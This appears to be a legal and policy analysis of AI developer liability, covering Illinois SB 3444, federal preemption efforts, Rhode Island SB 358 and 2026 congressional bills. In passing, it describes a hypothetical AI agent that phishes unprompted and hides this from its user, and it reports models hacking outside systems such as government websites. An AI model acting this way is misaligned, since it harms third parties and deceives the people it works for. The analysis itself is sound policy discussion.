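The bill would thus have removed liability for the extreme events where Weil and Arnold think it is most useful. The largest developers could easily pay $1 billion. Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. This weakens a possible defense of the bill, that lawsuits do little to deter very large disasters because no company could pay for them. Developers would also remain liable for smaller accidents, and precautions against those often help prevent larger ones. Those precautions would do less against dangers that rarely cause small accidents first, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

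### What victims received in earlier bargains

Two federal programs can help test Weil and Arnold's claim that safe harbors for such light duties would be historically unusual. The Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident but also provides money for victims. Nuclear companies fund shared insurance pools that pay once a plant's own insurance runs out, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The law on nuclear accidents also imposes strict liability, so victims need not prove carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs.

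When Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers in the 1980s, it too gave injured people something in return. They can claim compensation from a federal program without proving that anyone was at fault. Ball praised the program for its efficiency.

SB 3444 had no compensation fund, insurance requirement or strict liability. Nuclear plants and vaccines also need government approval before use, while a developer under SB 3444 would have approved its own safety plan. The nuclear and vaccine programs therefore support Weil and Arnold's argument, although two examples cannot show how rare such bargains have been.

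Weil's main objection is about prevention, so a compensation fund would not have answered it. He told Politico, according to PPC Land, that scientists understand reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no such consensus about AI. If government covered AI's extreme risks without similar regulation, he said, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks."

Charlie Bullock, a colleague of Weil's at the Institute for Law & AI, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. But the requirement would achieve little alongside SB 3444's shield, because the shield would leave almost no liability to insure.

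### OpenAI's support and retreat

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. According to Quartz, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. A spokesperson added that the company liked approaches that reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These arguments support consistent safety rules, but they don't justify freeing a developer from paying for a disaster it carelessly caused.

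Ball's argument for protecting developers from misuse claims would have been a better defense of the part of the shield that covered weapons. It does not apply to harm caused by models acting on their own, which the bill also covered.

Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview with Munis (2026) for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. He said that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. This is accurate for the two kinds of disaster that the bill covers, because a claim would have proceeded only with proof of intent or recklessness, or if the developer had failed to meet the publication conditions.

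Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, also thought the bill required very little of developers. She noted that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. But courts have not yet classified AI development as a highly dangerous activity, so the bill would at first have replaced a negligence standard with a recklessness standard. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but it would not cover the engineers who forgot a restriction.

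Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," Munis reported. That was an exaggeration, since developers would have stayed liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and to report dangerous incidents.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed SB 3444, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The group's description of the question, quoted from Wired in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*, does not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what residents think about liability protection with those conditions attached. Cunningham told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

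In May, Niedermeyer wrote in OpenAI's testimony, which Transformer obtained, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for support. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require developers to publish anything and only made publishing a protocol and a transparency report conditions for receiving the shield. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI."

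SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 after it had missed a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026). In July, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 still listed that as the bill's last action.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. It requires large developers to adopt safety frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The companies' support suggests that leading developers will accept outside audits without the immunity that SB 3444 offered in exchange for much weaker requirements.

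State officials enforce SB 315, and it gives injured people no new right to sue over violations, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This does not in itself take away an ordinary negligence claim.

### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed a similar exchange in Congress in June 2025. Her RISE Act, *S. 2081* (2025), covers errors by AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for these errors if it published technical descriptions of the product and clearly documented its known limitations for the professionals using it. As in Illinois, the immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The RISE Act is stricter about keeping information current. A developer that discovered a serious new type of failure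 would have to update its documents within 30 days or lose immunity for later harm caused by the failure to update. A patient could still sue a careless doctor. But if the doctor had used the product carefully and the developer had been merely negligent, the patient would have no claim against either, because the federal immunity would override state tort law.

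## Federal preemption of state AI liability law

The RISE Act would override state tort law only for AI tools that professionals use. Weeks before it was introduced, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI and automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted criminal penalties, laws that promoted innovation and "generally applicable" laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's version of June 5, 2025 dropped the exemption for criminal penalties and replaced the direct ban with a plan to withhold federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. The full Senate then rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

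### Frazier's case for the moratorium

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argued for federal preemption in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) while the Senate was still considering the bill. Lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Developers sell the same system nationwide, so each new state law adds legal work for the same product. Many bills used phrases such as "unreasonable risk" without specifying what they required or who had to comply. Large laboratories have compliance teams, but small developers may not be able to afford them.

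Frazier also doubted that states could apply such laws well. Attorneys general and courts may lack the technical knowledge, and few qualified independent auditors exist. Uneven enforcement might fall hardest on small companies. Developers might respond with "accountability theatre," producing paperwork instead of safer systems.

Frazier extended part of this criticism to ordinary tort law. He accepted that negligence has adapted to new technologies before, and he called lawsuits like the one against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted." But he thought it was too early to rely heavily on tort law while social norms about AI were still forming and nobody fully understood the technology. He argued that a judge without technical expertise could make a decision that shaped AI development in ways nobody intended. He wanted Congress to prevent fifty separate state regimes, partly to protect the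 country's lead in AI.

Most of the costs he described come from rules that set out in advance what developers must do. One of his examples was New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which required written safety protocols and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A law that only makes developers pay for injuries would not require auditors or safety paperwork.

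### Weil's reply

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered eight days later that Frazier had conflated different kinds of legal requirement. The basic elements of negligence are very similar across the states, although no federal statute makes them so. Weil argued that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because developers pay for the harm they cause and have no compliance steps that could differ between states.

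States could still disagree about which models and injuries a strict liability law covers, or who pays when a user is partly to blame. Some states already cap punitive damages. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would also add a compliance step that could vary by state. But most of these differences would change only how much a developer expects to pay. Conflicting requirements for how to build a model would be a bigger problem for a company selling one product nationwide.

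Weil did not directly answer the concern about small developers. Those with low-risk products should owe little in damages, but even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that large companies can afford lawyers and insurance more easily than startups and nonprofits can.

Weil agreed with Frazier that governments have limited expertise in managing AI risk, but he saw this as a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. Strict liability also means judges don't have to decide what a careful developer would have done, though they would still have to decide whether the AI system caused the injury, which can also be a technical question.

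Weil conceded that there is a reasonable argument for federal liability rules. They would be more consistent, and Congress could coordinate them with insurance, testing and disclosure requirements. But the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, and Congress's record on technology gave him little confidence that federal rules would follow.

Zephyr Teachout's essay in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) gives a reason to be more cautious about making AI liability law entirely federal. Companies can capture a federal regulator, so Teachout wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to be able to act independently. A federal liability law that let victims sue would preserve some of that independence.

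### Rhode Island SB 358

During this exchange, the Rhode Island bill that Weil had helped design was pending in the state Senate Judiciary Committee. It was meant for cases like his example of the agent that starts phishing unprompted and hides this from its user. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible.

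SB 358 would require plaintiffs to prove that the AI agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. This resembles the old rule that employers must pay for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers supervised them properly.

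Some torts, such as fraud, depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, and many people doubt that AI systems have one. The bill therefore creates a rebuttable presumption that an AI system had intent if a judge or jury would infer intent from similar behavior by a human.

Frazier objected that SB 358 departs significantly from negligence law because it could hold developers liable even if they exercised considerable care. He added that the presumption about mental states would make it much easier for plaintiffs to win. Both points are accurate, and the first describes what Weil wants the bill to do. But Frazier's summary omits the condition about users and intermediaries, which makes the bill sound broader than it is. If a user deliberately directed an agent to commit fraud, SB 358 would not make the developer strictly liable. His point about the presumption is stronger because it is unclear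 what evidence could show that a model lacked intent.

The New York bill that Weil has worked on has a similar purpose and is separate from the RAISE Act.

### What the moratorium would have left in place

Weil wrote that the moratorium would put "no accountability at all" in place of the mechanisms emerging in the states, but the House text does not support so strong a claim. It barred states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI systems, and it listed civil liability among the burdens they could not impose. But it exempted requirements under generally applicable laws that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Negligence law applies to everyone, so people injured by a careless developer would have had a good argument that they could still sue.

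Some supporters of preemption assumed that such suits would continue. The Cato Institute pointed out that existing law already addresses many concerns about fraud and discrimination. Frazier expected that, without clear federal rules, cases like the one against Character.AI would determine who pays for harm from AI.

But the exception might not have protected these suits. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means in this context. An article in Just Security says the question is whether a law singles out AI, but warns that courts may interpret the phrase in ways legislators did not expect. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argues that the moratorium would have blocked even product liability claims under general laws, because the Supreme Court treats such claims as a form of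 regulation.

The Supreme Court's preemption decisions are not uniform. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal boating statute that displaced a state "law or regulation" on safety standards did not displace common law claims, which are based on judge-made law.

Developers could also have argued that AI negligence cases failed the condition of equal treatment. If a jury found a company negligent for omitting a technique that keeps AI agents within their instructions, the company could say that ordinary software has no equivalent, so the verdict burdened AI alone. The argument is weak because every negligence verdict concerns the precautions suited to a particular product or activity, but courts might still have taken years to reject it.

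SB 358 would almost certainly have been unenforceable, because it creates a form of liability that applies only to AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that the moratorium would probably cover at least those state laws that impose civil liability specifically on AI systems. It is harder to predict what would have happened if judges had classified frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants, because they would have been applying a general doctrine to reach a result specific to AI.

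The moratorium would therefore have left the victims in the phishing example with no claim against a careful developer, and state legislatures could not have created one for ten years. People injured by a developer's carelessness would probably have kept their claims, though they might have had to litigate over the exception first.

### When federal approval displaces state lawsuits

Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show how much preemption depends on the wording of the federal statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through a review that took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The federal medical device statute barred states from imposing safety requirements that differed from federal ones or added to them. The Court held 8–1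 that tort duties count as requirements, so Riegel's negligence and strict liability claims failed. Patients could still sue a manufacturer under state law for violating the federal requirements.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled against preemption. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug that entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court upheld the jury's award of more than $6 million, 6 to 3, noting that state lawsuits can reveal dangers that regulators have missed.

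Federal approval of an AI model would therefore not automatically block tort claims. The outcome would depend largely on whether Congress included a preemption clause or the kind of savings clause that Weil proposes. The moratorium was unusual compared with *Riegel* because it would have blocked state liability laws for AI without requiring any federal review of the models. Riegel lost his claims over a device that a federal agency had examined in detail.

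### The executive order and the drafts of early 2026

President Trump revived the campaign for preemption with an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose broadband funding. The order could not abolish anyone's right to sue, because only Congress can preempt state law so broadly. By June 2026, according to Jung, only the Justice Department had met the order's deadlines. The department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI Act, and the court had blocked enforcement of that law.

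Colorado's act concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case did not test a tort statute. The funding threat affected liability legislation more directly. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes how a Missouri bill on AI liability drew opposition because it might cost the state $900 million in broadband money.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state laws on AI developer liability (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). This request conflicts directly with Weil's position, and such a law would probably displace bills like SB 358. But Congress would first have to pass the law, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calculated in late 2025 that Republicans would need seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster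 of an ordinary bill.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft that same month that would do much more for injured people. It would expose developers to federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (Stone, 2026). The draft would override state laws that conflict with some of its provisions, but its savings clause protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." The reference to common law removes much of the doubt that surrounded the 2025 moratorium. The draft would also void contracts that unreasonably limit liability, whereas Weil is fairly relaxed about such contracts with users. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by late March.

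The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes a similar approach. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would create a federal product liability claim and displace state law only where the two conflict.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but they could still enforce general laws and rules on how people deploy and use AI.

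Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive under this draft. SB 358 might or might not, since it makes the developer pay but applies only when a system injures someone in use. House Democrats opposed the draft, while Anthropic wanted courts to read the preemption clause narrowly. In July, House members introduced a stand-alone bill with some of the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

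Weil's June 2025 article predates all these measures, so it does not evaluate them. Blackburn's liability provisions would meet its criteria better than the White House framework would.

### The autumn 2026 push for developer liability

By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal liability for such attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It describes only plans to introduce the bill, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the senators had introduced it.

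A federal claim that required proof of recklessness would help victims if it added to their state claims, but if it replaced those claims it would protect careless developers, much as Illinois's SB 3444 would have done. A savings clause would preserve the state claims.

At a hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm went further and proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. He also suggested letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue under the federal computer crime statute.

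A week later, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Weil is most concerned with protecting these third parties.

By then, the Trump administration was also speaking in favor of liability. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful its developer must be. Bessent and Sacks's argument is also hard to reconcile with the administration's March framework, which asked Congress to override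 state laws on developer liability.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had warned about this use of liability. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause but objected to people on the "technolibertarian right" who treat this as a reason not to regulate. He pointed out that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he had made the related point to Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more.

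Weil's writing could be used the way Marcus describes. His reply to Frazier calls liability a better approach than either prescriptive regulation or government approval, and an opponent of regulation could quote that line accurately. But Weil also supports testing and transparency requirements and has not ruled out government approval of new models. Marcus instead puts regulation first, writing that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. That is too strong, because negligence suits do not depend on new AI rules.

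Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading Senate talks on an AI bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty or would keep their state tort claims. If the bill included a clause like the one at issue in *Riegel*, government clearance of a model could protect its developer from negligence suits. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections.
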